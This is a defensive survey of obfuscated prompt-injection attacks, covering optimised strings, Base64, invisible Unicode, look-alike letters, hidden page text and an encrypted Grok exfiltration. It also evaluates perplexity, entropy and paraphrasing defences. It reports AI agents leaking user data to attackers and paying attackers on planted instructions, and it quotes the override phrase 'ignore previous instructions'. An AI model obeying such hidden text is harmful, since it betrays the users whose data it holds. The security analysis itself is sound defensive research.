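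However, perplexity is a poor measure of how hard the strings are to read. The string with the highest perplexity is one for Llama 3.1, and an English speaker can still make out its request for two nouns from "this conversation". LeChat's personal-data string is considerably harder to follow, even though its perplexity is less than a seventh as high. A few very improbable tokens can raise the perplexity of a short text without making the words around them unreadable.

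The researchers evidently judged readability by eye as well as by perplexity, since they rejected the first personal-data string for LeChat as too readable even though it met the perplexity criterion. For the second search, they started from that string and replaced its revealing words with punctuation marks, after which it no longer produced a correct call in any test conversation. The search then filled the gaps with other tokens and raised the rate of correct calls to 100 per cent, so the new tokens must have restored something the model needed.

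Even the final version contains recognisable English, including "information", "names" and "conversation". The attacker's domain name also follows an ordinary "https://", so anyone who has used a web browser could spot the link. Willison (2024), in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*, printed a plain prompt next to its obfuscated version, which still contained several English phrases.

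A test with readers would have to measure both whether people can tell what a string does and whether they would paste it into a chat that contains their phone number. People probably can't tell what most of the twelve strings do, at least if they aren't looking for an attack. Willison explains that the idea is to make users easier to trick, because they can't see that the prompt is meant to steal data. But a jumble of seven scripts, as in LeChat's personal-data string, also looks odder than a polite English sentence. Cluley advises readers to avoid prompts they don't understand, and anyone who already does so would be safe from that string. Without an experiment, it is hard to say whether obfuscation gains the attacker more victims than it scares off.

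### Disclosure and the vendors' fixes

The researchers told Mistral about the attack on 9 September 2024. The company rated it medium severity and fixed it on 13 September, when it stopped displaying images from outside servers. The researchers confirmed that the fix works and note on their project page that users now see a placeholder instead of the image. The change blocks the request to the attacker's server but doesn't stop the model from following the obfuscated prompt.

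In its public list of changes, Mistral AI credited two of the researchers with reporting the method and pointed out that the attack required users to paste the prompt themselves and give the model personal data. It added, "No user was impacted and no data was exfiltrated." The company didn't explain how it had established this. Cluley is more cautious and reports no evidence that malicious attackers had used the technique.

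The makers of ChatGLM took much longer to respond. The researchers first wrote to them on 18 September and tried several other channels before receiving a reply on 18 October, which said that work on the problem had begun. The paper appeared the next day. According to the project page, the attack still worked on ChatGLM on 21 October. The same page contained complete strings and instructions for trying them, so ChatGLM's users were exposed to a public attack for at least a few days.

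Willison thinks every chat interface should restrict images as Mistral did, but some vendors were slow to do so. The security firm PromptArmor reported the same leak in HuggingChat, an app for chatting with various models, to the vendor in December 2025, and published *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* after receiving no response. The Hacker News reported in May 2026 that ChatGPT automatically loaded images whose addresses came from web pages it had summarised, and neither case required an optimised string.

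### Later replications

No independent group is known to have repeated the experiments. Promptfoo's *Agent Tool Misuse Attacks*, part of a catalogue of vulnerabilities in AI systems, lists Imprompter's results as reported only in the paper, with no documented reproduction. The researchers released their code and training data, so others could rerun the searches and the local tests on the same open models. The product results are harder to check because LeChat no longer loads the images and the models behind both assistants may have changed since 2024. Someone could still test whether a newer model writes the link, but if it didn't, that wouldn't show that the original result was wrong.

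## What other ways are there to hide an instruction from people and filters?

An attacker can also encode an instruction, write it in characters that screens don't show, or put it in a part of a web page that browsers don't display. These methods take much less effort than optimising a string, but someone with the right tool can recover the original sentence.

| Method | Who can recover the instruction | What the model must do | Dependence on the model |
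|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string | Nobody by inspection | Respond to the tokens as the search intended | Strong |
| Base64 or a simple cipher | Anyone with a decoder | Decode the text, with or without code | Works on models that know the code |
| Strong encryption with the key supplied | Anyone with the key and standard software | Run code | Depends mainly on the agent's tools |
| Invisible characters | Anyone who inspects the text with software | Receive the characters and work out the code | Varies between makers |
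| Look-alike letters | Anyone who reads the text | Recognise the letters | Probably weak |
| Hidden page text | Anyone who views the page source | Understand ordinary language | Weak, but the software that prepares the page matters |

### Encodings and simple ciphers

Base64 is a standard way of writing data with 64 common characters, and email programs use it for attachments. It takes three letters at a time, treats them as 24 binary digits and rewrites them as four characters that each represent six digits. "Nam" becomes "TmFt", and the instruction "Name a city" becomes "TmFtZSBhIGNpdHk=". Base64 uses no key, so anyone who recognises the format can undo it with a free decoder. A filter that searches for the word "city" will find nothing unless it decodes the text first.

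A model without a code tool has to decode the text using what it learned in training. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) tested this on harmless texts and found that models could decrypt only codes that occur in their training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the easy ciphers, followed by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and all of them struggled with harder ones.

A cipher that is easy for people can still be hard for a model. Bacon's cipher replaces each letter with a group of five, but the models failed at it. The researchers attribute this to the cipher's rarity in training data and the length of the encrypted text, which takes about eight times as many tokens as the original.

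Models can also understand a cipher without decoding it accurately. The Atbash cipher reverses the alphabet, so "Oslo" becomes "Lhol". According to *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), GPT models recognized the pattern but made mistakes in the decoded text. These mistakes may not matter to an attacker, because a model that decodes "Name a city" as "Nome a city" can still follow the instruction. A mistake in the attacker's web address would matter much more, because it would send the data to the wrong place.

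### Encrypted instructions and the Grok case

A model cannot undo strong encryption by itself, even with the key, but an agent that can run code can use ordinary decryption software. In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI described an attack based on this, which it calls cryptographic context injection, in *Zero-click Grok data theft*.

The attacker publishes a web page containing an encrypted instruction, the key and a request to decrypt it. When a user asks the assistant to summarise the page, an input filter may check the text first, but the filter doesn't run code, so it can't decrypt the instruction. The model then runs a program that does. Adversa AI argues that this also helps the attacker because the instruction now appears as the output of the model's own code, which the model treats as more trustworthy than text from a stranger's page.

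In the demonstration, Grok, xAI's assistant, sent the attacker the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every prompt the user had written in the conversation. It put these into a web address and opened that address, much as the Imprompter agents did with their browsing tools. The user had only asked for a summary and saw no warning.

The attack on Google's Gemini was a jailbreak, because the encrypted text was in the user's own prompt. Gemini produced content it normally refuses to write, and a modified version of the attack made it reveal its confidential system instructions. Rony Utevsky, Adversa AI's lead researcher, explained in The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* that the Grok attack doesn't work on Gemini because the code Gemini runs cannot reach outside websites.

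Adversa AI reported the Grok flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and it didn't answer two further messages in August. The attack still worked on 19 August. SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year, did not respond to The Register's request for comment. Arntz (2026) wrote in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* on 25 August that xAI had still taken no action.

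Adversa AI didn't report the jailbreak to Google, whose disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. The attack's success rate on Gemini nevertheless fell sharply between June and August. The researchers don't know whether Google changed its filters, the model or both.

Adversa AI's demonstration shows that the method worked on a product in public use, but the company gave no success rates. It also withheld the working text, and it sells a product that it says blocks the attack. Without a comparison with Base64 or plain language, it is hard to tell how much the encryption contributed, or whether a weaker encoding would have got past the same filters.

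### Characters that screens don't show

Computers store text as numbers, and the Unicode standard assigns a number to every character. Some characters have no visible shape of their own. Zero-width joiners, for instance, help display Indian scripts and combined emoji. Another 256 characters, called variation selectors, change how the preceding character looks. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) explains that they have no visible effect after an ordinary letter.

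Whether a character is invisible depends partly on the software. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Of these, 130 had no visible effect in any of the three, but the researchers caution that some may show up in other programs.

An attacker can insert invisible characters into a visible word. The word "city" with an invisible character in the middle looks the same on screen, but a search for those four letters fails. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) shows that the tokens change too, so a filter that looks for a known sequence of tokens also finds no match.

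Attackers can also write a whole message in invisible characters. If one invisible character stands for 0 and another for 1, eight of them can encode a letter. The 12 characters of "Reply VIOLET", including the space, then become 96 invisible ones, which could sit between two words of an ordinary question. A shorter method uses an obsolete part of Unicode that has an invisible counterpart for each ordinary letter. A person could copy either kind of message from a website without noticing, but software that lists the characters would reveal it immediately.

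In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested whether models follow such messages. He wrote 30 trivia questions and hid a different answer in each one, using both methods. A model counted as following the hidden instruction if it gave only the hidden answer. Some tests included a hint in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), and some gave the model a tool for running Python code. The table averages over both methods and all hint levels.

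| Model | Without code tool | With code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The high figures depend on the hints. Without a hint, the models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1 per cent of the time without a code tool and 0 to 11 per cent of the time with one. With both a hint and the tool, the rate reached 98 to 100 per cent in the most susceptible combinations. Graves therefore thinks the tests with hints mainly measure what the models can decode. Someone who controls only a web page can't write in the system prompt, but might be able to put a hint on the page, as the attacker in the Grok case did with the request to decrypt. People could then read the hint, even if they couldn't read the instruction.

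The best method also depended on the model's maker. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70 per cent of the messages written in zeros and ones but almost none of those in invisible letters. Claude Opus 4 followed all the messages in invisible letters and 48 to 68 per cent of those in zeros and ones. Graves suspects this is because the companies split text into tokens differently, but he didn't test it. An attacker who doesn't know which model will read the text could include both versions.

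Graves also compared the polite "Reply VIOLET" with a version that began by ordering the model to ignore its previous instructions. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 followed the order less often than the polite version, while Claude Sonnet 4 followed it more often, at 59.6 per cent against 43.7. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the order always came with full decoding rules and the polite version sometimes came with no hint. This difference could account for the rise in Sonnet's figure, and it makes the other two models' resistance more impressive.

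### Letters that look alike

The Cyrillic "о" and the Latin "o" look the same in most fonts but are different characters. If someone writes "Oslo" with a Cyrillic letter, a person still reads the name of the city, but a search for the Latin spelling misses it. So look-alike letters hide an instruction from simple filters much better than from people.

*Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) describes a harmless case. Grok 3 apparently searched posts on X whenever it answered a question. A user posted an instruction written in letters from other scripts that look like Latin letters. Willison reported that Grok then answered any prompt containing a certain made-up word with a haiku praising an AI product. A person who came across the post could have read it with a little effort, but they would have had to find it first.

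### Text that the browser doesn't show

A web page is a file containing text and formatting instructions that tell the browser what to display. An author can hide a sentence by making its letters white or tiny, moving it off the screen, or telling the browser to skip it. The sentence remains in the file in plain language, where anyone who opens the page source can read it. A model can also read it as ordinary text, but only if the software that prepares the page passes it on.

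Saxton (2026), who runs a system of AI agents at home, tested this with a fake council page about bin collections, described in *Hidden prompts in web content*. The page gave the price of a subscription as £52 and contained six instructions for AI assistants. One told the assistant to say that the service was free, and others asked it to run a command or email private files. He put them in:

- a comment in the page's code,
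- the description attached to an image,
- a block that browsers don't display,
- white text on white,
- a one-pixel element, and
- a visible note addressed to AI assistants.

The software that extracted the page's text left out the comment and the image description, so neither reached a model. It also removed the styling from the other four, so they arrived looking like any other sentence on the page.

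Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, including through an agent that could write files and send email. Each time the assistant gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrustworthy and ignored them. He confirmed afterwards that no file, task or email had appeared. The test covered only one page on one person's system, and he doesn't rely on the result because the next page will be worded differently.

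In larger tests, some models did obey. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, collected instructions aimed at AI systems from real web pages, most of them hidden from visitors. With a fourth colleague, they asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 different instructions. They prepared each page in four ways.

| Version of the page | Model followed the instruction | Model gave no usable answer |
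|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues think that the code helps models because it shows that a sentence is hidden, whereas in plain text the sentence looks like the rest of the page. Part of the difference arose because the HTML and the full responses were often too long for the smaller models, which then failed to answer. The plain-text figure may also be too low. Converting a page to text usually removes comments, as it did in Saxton's test, so some of the instructions may never have reached the models.

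### What attackers use in practice

Khodayari and colleagues found the instructions by searching 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, along with two smaller sources, for nearly 4,000 typical phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After checking the matches, they were left with 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. In the main source, about one website in 87,000 contained such an instruction.

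| Where the instruction was | Number |
|---|---|
| Headers that the server sends with the page | 7,887 |
| Ordinary page elements | 4,608 |
| Structured data for search engines | 1,996 |
| Comments in the code | 675 |
| Page metadata, such as the title | 221 |

Of these places, browsers normally display only the ordinary page elements. When the researchers loaded the pages, they judged 2,703 of the instructions in those elements to be hidden and 236 to be visible. The rest had disappeared or were on pages that wouldn't load. The most common trick was low contrast between text and background (2,397 cases), followed by covering the text with something else (1,860). Many pages combined several tricks. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast was below 4.5 to 1, a common minimum for accessibility, so some of it may have been merely hard to read.

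Site owners had written over three-quarters of these instructions, often to disrupt programs that copy their pages or to stop AI systems from using their content. Only 13 of the 15,387 tried to extract confidential information.

Google ran a similar search for known patterns and had to discard many articles that only discussed prompt injection. It found a few attempts at data theft but no significant number of advanced attacks, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Neither study provides much evidence of how common encoded text or optimised strings are, because a search for English phrases can't find an instruction that contains none.

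Security companies that examine individual attacks have found a wider range of methods. OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild* reports that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, identified 22 techniques on real web pages, including obfuscated text. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the email security company Barracuda named four frequent ways of hiding instructions: code comments, text made invisible by styling, Base64 and zero-width characters. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign it analysed was.

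Simple methods can be enough. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described a fake software documentation page with instructions for AI agents hidden in off-screen text and structured data. The instructions told agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key from the attacker. Four of the 26 models Zscaler tested made the payment (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). Given these results, an attacker has little reason to spend hours searching for an optimised string, at least until filters catch the plain text.

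### Why better models may make more encodings usable

An encoding is useful to an attacker only if the model can undo it. As models improve, they learn more codes from their training data and get better at applying an unfamiliar rule explained in the prompt. A model with a tool for running code can also undo encryption that no model could undo unaided. Each of these advances gives attackers more ways to get an instruction past filters that don't decode text.

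Some evidence suggests that this is happening. The 2025 studies found that models could handle only codes common in their training data. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, reports that previous-generation models produced gibberish in an arbitrary cipher, but several newer ones could communicate in it. In Graves's tests with the code tool, GPT-5.2 followed hidden instructions about 13 times as often as the older, smaller GPT-4o mini.

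But a model that can decode an instruction doesn't have to obey it. Claude Opus 4 followed fewer hidden instructions than Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model in the same family. When the hidden text was in plain language and needed no decoding, weaker models were at greater risk. In Khodayari and colleagues' test, small models followed 4.2 per cent of the instructions, compared with 0.6 per cent for closed commercial models. The commercial models also pointed out the injection in a quarter of their answers, and the small models did so in about a twentieth.

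More capable models could therefore be more vulnerable to encoded instructions but less vulnerable to plain hidden ones. Graves's scores can't separate the two effects, because a model gives the visible answer whether it fails to decode the message or decodes it and ignores it.

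## Can a filter for unnatural text catch these prompts?

A filter can catch most optimised strings by their high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. It does much worse against attacks written in fluent language. It also blocks some harmless text, because people often give language models text that doesn't read like prose.

To set up a perplexity filter, a developer

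1. picks a language model to do the scoring, either the assistant's own or a separate one,
2. measures the perplexity of a sample of harmless inputs,
3. sets a threshold that only a small share of them exceed, such as 1 in 200, and
4. blocks every new input that scores above it.

The filter's false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises this rate. The developer can set the threshold without examples of attacks, so the filter can catch new kinds of strings.

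Alon and Kamfonas published one of the first detectors of unnatural text in 2023, about a month after GCG appeared. Mura, Piras and colleagues write in *LatentBreak* (2025) that the detector caught jailbreaks with an optimised string attached but not those written by people.

Some products use a gibberish scanner, a classifier trained on labelled examples to tell gibberish from normal text. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) describes the one in the LLM Guard toolkit. Obadinma and Zhu studied attacks that make a model report less confidence in its answers, and found that most defences against them were useless or made things worse. Some of the attacks were only common typos or swapped synonyms, which a scanner could hardly block without also blocking people who type carelessly.

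### Short strings in long documents

The simplest filter computes one perplexity for the whole input, so a long document can hide a short string. Suppose a web page has 2,000 tokens with an average loss of 2, or a perplexity of 7.4, and an attacker adds 20 tokens with an average loss of 9, or a perplexity of about 8,100. The average loss of the whole page rises only to 2.07 and its perplexity to 7.9, which is too small a change for any usable threshold to separate this page from a clean one.

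*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) found whole-text scores ineffective for detecting documents that an attacker has planted in a collection the model searches. Its detector splits each text into two parts and compares their perplexities, which tend to differ more in planted texts than in legitimate ones. It also checks the higher of the two perplexities, which helps when both are similarly high.

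Mura and colleagues use a finer method. Their filter scores the first ten tokens, moves along by one token, scores the next ten, and continues to the end. If ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on are the losses of the individual tokens, the window that starts at token t has the perplexity

exp((ℓₜ + ℓₜ₊₁ + … + ℓₜ₊₉)/10).

The filter keeps only the highest value. On the web page above, that would be about 8,100, however long the page is.

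Moving the window one token at a time matters for short strings. Jain and colleagues proposed an earlier version in 2023 that cut the text into separate blocks. If a ten-token string with an average loss of 9 is split evenly between two ten-token blocks, each block contains five strange tokens and five normal ones. The average loss in each block is then 5.5, and the perplexity is only about 245.

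### How well the filter catches noise

Mura and colleagues set their filter's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of 600 harmless prompts from three public collections. They then tested the filter on jailbreaks made for 13 open-weight models, using 159 harmful requests. The table gives the success rates on two of the models. With the filter on, an attack counts as successful only if it gets past the filter and the model complies.

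| Kind of jailbreak | Vicuna 13B, no filter | Vicuna 13B, with filter | Qwen 7B, no filter | Qwen 7B, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG string added to the request | 89.9% | 0% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Long readable template plus a string | 84.9% | 3.1% | 82.4% | 3.1% |
| Prompt that another language model wrote | 70.0% | 14.5% | 69.8% | 20.1% |
| The researchers' own fluent prompts | 74.8% | 66.7% | 87.4% | 83.7% |

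No GCG attack succeeded against any of the 13 models once the filter was on. Strings from a second gradient-based method also failed on every model except Llama 3.2 3B, where the success rate fell only from 8.2 to 7.6 per cent.

A more recent test had a similar result. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) used a filter set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of 735 real user prompts. The filter caught all of the paper's randomly generated attack prompts but missed a third of its more natural ones.

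Fu and colleagues do not report testing a filter on the Imprompter strings, but their perplexity figures suggest that one would have caught them. The twelve final strings scored between about 1,900 and 57,000, while the plain-language attacks scored no more than 616. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would therefore have stopped all the strings but none of the plain-language attacks.

This is about the easiest test a perplexity filter could have, because the researchers used high perplexity as a sign that a string was well obfuscated. An attacker who expected a filter would have a reason to keep perplexity low.

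### Harmless text that looks unnatural

Ordinary text scores below 10 on the model that Fu and colleagues used, so even their plain-language prompts scored at least 11 times as high. These prompts are understandable English, but they contain web addresses, brackets and pieces of Markdown. The shortest of them has the highest score, 616, probably in part because the first few tokens of a text are hard to predict without earlier context, and they make up more of a short prompt.

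People often paste similar material into chat assistants, including error messages, program code, lists of part numbers and notes in two languages. A perplexity threshold just above the level of ordinary prose would block much of it. Fu and colleagues point out that harmless prompts tuned by a program can also have high perplexity.

A filter can also misjudge specialist writing. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) compares clean documents with fluent ones that an attacker planted to spoil a model's answers. In a collection of financial texts, the clean documents had an average perplexity of 20.1 and the planted ones 11.4. A filter that blocked the documents with the highest perplexity in that collection would have removed mainly clean ones.

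The false-positive rate also rises with the length of the input, because a window filter flags a text if any one window exceeds the threshold. Suppose a harmless passage of 50 tokens has a 0.5 per cent chance of triggering the filter. A document of 2,000 tokens contains 40 such passages. If they are independent, the chance that at least one triggers it is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 per cent. A threshold that suits short chat messages may therefore be far too strict for web pages and reports, which are the usual sources of third-party text.

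The same effect may explain part of the table above. Mura and colleagues found that the prompts written by another language model were often more than five times as long as the original requests and tended to contain local peaks in perplexity. The filter may have caught many of them because they were wordy.

### Why most alarms are false

When attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms for each attack caught. Suppose an assistant receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the harmless inputs would catch 95 attacks and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

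| | Attacks | Harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 5,000 |
| Let through | 5 | about 994,900 |

Only about one alarm in 54 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could flag no more than 95 harmless inputs, or about one in 10,500. A sample of 600 prompts is too small to set such a strict threshold. Mura and colleagues set theirs at 0.5 per cent, and even that depends on the three or four strangest prompts in their sample.

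In some uses, attacks may be rarer than the invented figure of one in 10,000 inputs. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions aimed at AI systems on about one website in 87,000, and few of those tried to steal anything. If attacks were rarer, an even smaller share of the filter's alarms would be for real attacks.

How much this matters depends on what the software does after an alarm. If it refuses the input, 5,000 requests per million go unanswered, and the people who sent them may not know why. If it passes the input to a slower and more accurate check, 5,000 extra checks per million requests add little work. A perplexity filter therefore makes more sense as a first stage than as the only check.

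### Does fluent text give the attacker away?

Attackers can write fluent prompts with low perplexity, which a perplexity filter is unlikely to flag. *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), an audit of input defences, reports that a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* measures the overlap with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For the planted documents, AUROC was 0.55 in a collection of general questions, 0.76 in a collection of multi-step questions, and 0.20 for the financial texts. Reversing the filter to block unusually smooth text would have worked better on the financial documents, but it would also have penalised the most clearly written honest ones.

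But an attacker who switches to fluent text may no longer be able to hide the instruction from people. Alice would have had a fair chance of noticing a prompt that asked in plain English for names and phone numbers to be put into a web address. The plain-language version also worked less often than the optimised string in the tests on LeChat. When a person reads the text before using it, a filter can therefore help even if the attacker gets past it, because it pushes the attacker to write instructions that the person can understand.

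This benefit isn't guaranteed, since text can be fluent without revealing its purpose. The readable but irrelevant prompts that Batorski and colleagues collected could steer a model towards option A in a multiple-choice test, and a reader could understand every word without guessing the effect. Fu and colleagues write that prompts can have low perplexity and still be obfuscated to people. They base this on earlier work and give no example. Stealing data is harder than favouring option A because the text must specify which details to pick out and where to send them. It is difficult to do that in natural sentences without a careful reader noticing, although a reader who doesn't know the language would not notice.

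The benefit also disappears if nobody reads the text. An attacker who hides an instruction in white letters on a white page can write it fluently without making people more likely to notice it.

### Watching for a rise in uncertainty

Some researchers look for signs of optimisation that remain even when the text is fluent. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, May 2026) presents a detector that tracks the model's uncertainty from token to token and raises an alarm when that uncertainty stays unusually high.

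They measure uncertainty by entropy. If p(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v as the next one, the entropy at that point is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the textbook example "So long and thanks for", with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 for four possible words, the entropy is 1.21. It has that value whichever word comes next, whereas the loss depends on the word. So entropy describes how open the situation was, and loss describes how surprising the outcome was.

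Alshaalan and Rodrigues reason that high entropy helps an attacker because many tokens are then plausible, and the search can choose among them without making the text less fluent. An optimised string may therefore contain no single highly improbable token, even though the entropy of the model's predictions stays higher than usual for a long stretch.

To detect this, they need to know what is usual. They take it from the system prompt, which stays the same and comes before every user's message. The detector

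1. calculates the entropy at each token of the system prompt and takes the median as the normal level,
2. takes the typical distance from that median as its unit of measurement,
3. calculates how many units above or below normal the entropy is at each token of the user's message, and
4. adds these deviations to a running total, which can never fall below zero.

If Zₜ is the deviation at token t, the total is Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ). The detector raises an alarm when Wₜ reaches a threshold. The statistician E. S. Page published this procedure in 1954 for continuous inspection, where a small lasting change matters more than a single odd reading.

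In this example with made-up numbers, the first five tokens are a harmless question and an optimised string starts at the sixth.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

With a threshold of 4, the detector raises the alarm at the ninth token, although no single deviation is remarkable. The total was last zero at the fifth token, so the detector estimates that the string began at the sixth. The assistant's model already calculates the necessary probabilities when it reads the message, so the detector adds almost no computation.

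### The test against window filters

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 harmful requests with optimised strings added at the end. The strings came from five methods, including GCG and several that aim for fluent text. For comparison, the researchers selected 1,012 harmless prompts from a multilingual collection of questions and a collection of instructions, choosing them to match the distribution of perplexities in the fluent attacks.

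This choice makes whole-text perplexity useless by design, and its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.51 on all six models tested. The comparison with window filters is more informative. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that were attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that the detector flagged). With equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, flagging every prompt would score 0.67.

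| Model | Best window filter | Entropy detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The entropy detector did better on five models and about equally well on Vicuna 7B, where the window filter had the higher AUROC. The researchers tried five window sizes and picked the best for each model, which favored the window filters. But the windows did not overlap, which put the filters at a disadvantage. A window that moves by one token, like that of Mura and colleagues, might have narrowed the gap.

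The detector was also better at locating the string. On Llama 2 7B, 80 per cent of the prompts it flagged were attacks in which the alarm fell inside the string, and the other 20 per cent were harmless. For the window filters, the share with the alarm only inside the string was between 17 and 46 per cent. With an accurate location, the software could cut out the suspicious part and keep the user's question.

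Entropy itself contributes little to this success. In a further test on Llama 2 7B, the researchers kept the running total but computed it from each token's ordinary loss.

| What the detector measures | Running total | One-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Adding up the deviations raised the F1 score by 12 to 14 points, and loss worked better than entropy with either method. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy in the rest of their work because it let them take the normal level from the system prompt. A developer who has a good sample of harmless traffic might do better with a running total of the losses that perplexity filters already use.

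### False alarms and unfamiliar attacks

The detector's false-positive rate was high. In a separate experiment with 724 attacks, it caught 83 to 84 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 18 to 29 per cent of the harmless prompts, depending on how unusual those prompts were. The window filter used for comparison did worse, and flagged 99 per cent of harmless prompts chosen to have about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks.

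At a false-positive rate of 18 per cent, the assistant with a million inputs would have about 180,000 false alarms and some 84 real ones. Real traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms, because the researchers deliberately picked odd harmless prompts and set the threshold for the best F1 score, which doesn't put much weight on avoiding false alarms. But they examined the detector's alarms at two settings, and even the stricter one had a false-positive rate of about 10 per cent, 20 times the rate that Mura and colleagues allowed.

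The entropy detector also lost its advantage over window filters when tested on an unfamiliar kind of attack. The researchers set the threshold using four of the five attack methods and tested it on the fifth, taking each in turn. The average F1 score was 0.47 for the entropy detector and 0.48 for the best window filter. The drop from around 0.8 is partly due to the mix of prompts. Each test had about 200 attacks and over 1,000 harmless prompts, so the same false-positive rate produced a lower precision. The detector still ranked attacks above harmless prompts about as well as before, but so did the window filters.

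Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using the detector to decide which inputs need a closer look. They tested this on a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4 per cent of them attacks. For the closer look they used Llama Guard, a language model from Meta that judges whether a request is safe. The older of two versions took about half a second per check. Sending Llama Guard only the prompts that the detector flagged avoided 42 per cent of the checks, compared with 18 per cent for the best window filter, and the F1 score stayed about the same. Well over half of the harmless prompts still went to Llama Guard.

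This arrangement might not have protected Alice. Llama Guard checks for requests that break safety rules, such as a request for instructions on building weapons, and a request to display a picture breaks none of them. To protect her, the second check would have to detect prompt injection.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also did not test the detector against attackers who know about it, and they acknowledge that such attackers could try to make strings that raise the entropy less. They tested only strings at the end of a user's message, on models with at most 14 billion parameters, and left strings in web pages and other retrieved text to future work. Retrieved text can change style partway through, for example with a quotation, a table or a passage of code, and these changes might also shift the model's uncertainty.

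## Do rewriting the input and trained detectors do better?

Rewriting the input works well against many optimised strings, which tend to fail when a few tokens change. It does little against attacks written in ordinary sentences, and it often makes the assistant's answers worse. Trained detectors can catch either kind of attack if it resembles their training examples, but attackers who adapt to a detector usually get past it.

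### Paraphrasing

The simplest way to rewrite an input is to have a second language model paraphrase it, so that the assistant sees only the new version. An ordinary request should keep its meaning, but an optimised string should stop working because the second model is unlikely to reproduce its exact tokens.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested paraphrasing as a defense soon after GCG appeared, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase harmful requests that had GCG strings attached and measured how often three open models complied.

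| Model | String attached | String attached, then paraphrased | No string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed almost all of the string's effect. Alpaca complied with nearly every harmful request even without the string, so there was little effect to remove. GPT-3.5 also sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request, which gave some protection. It might not have refused to paraphrase a request to put names into a web address.

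Paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions by about 10 to 15 per cent. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Paraphrasing also adds a model run before every answer, and it is useless when the exact wording matters, such as in proofreading or debugging. Jain and colleagues therefore consider it most realistic to paraphrase only the inputs that a filter has flagged. If the filter flags a harmless input by mistake, the user then gets a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal.

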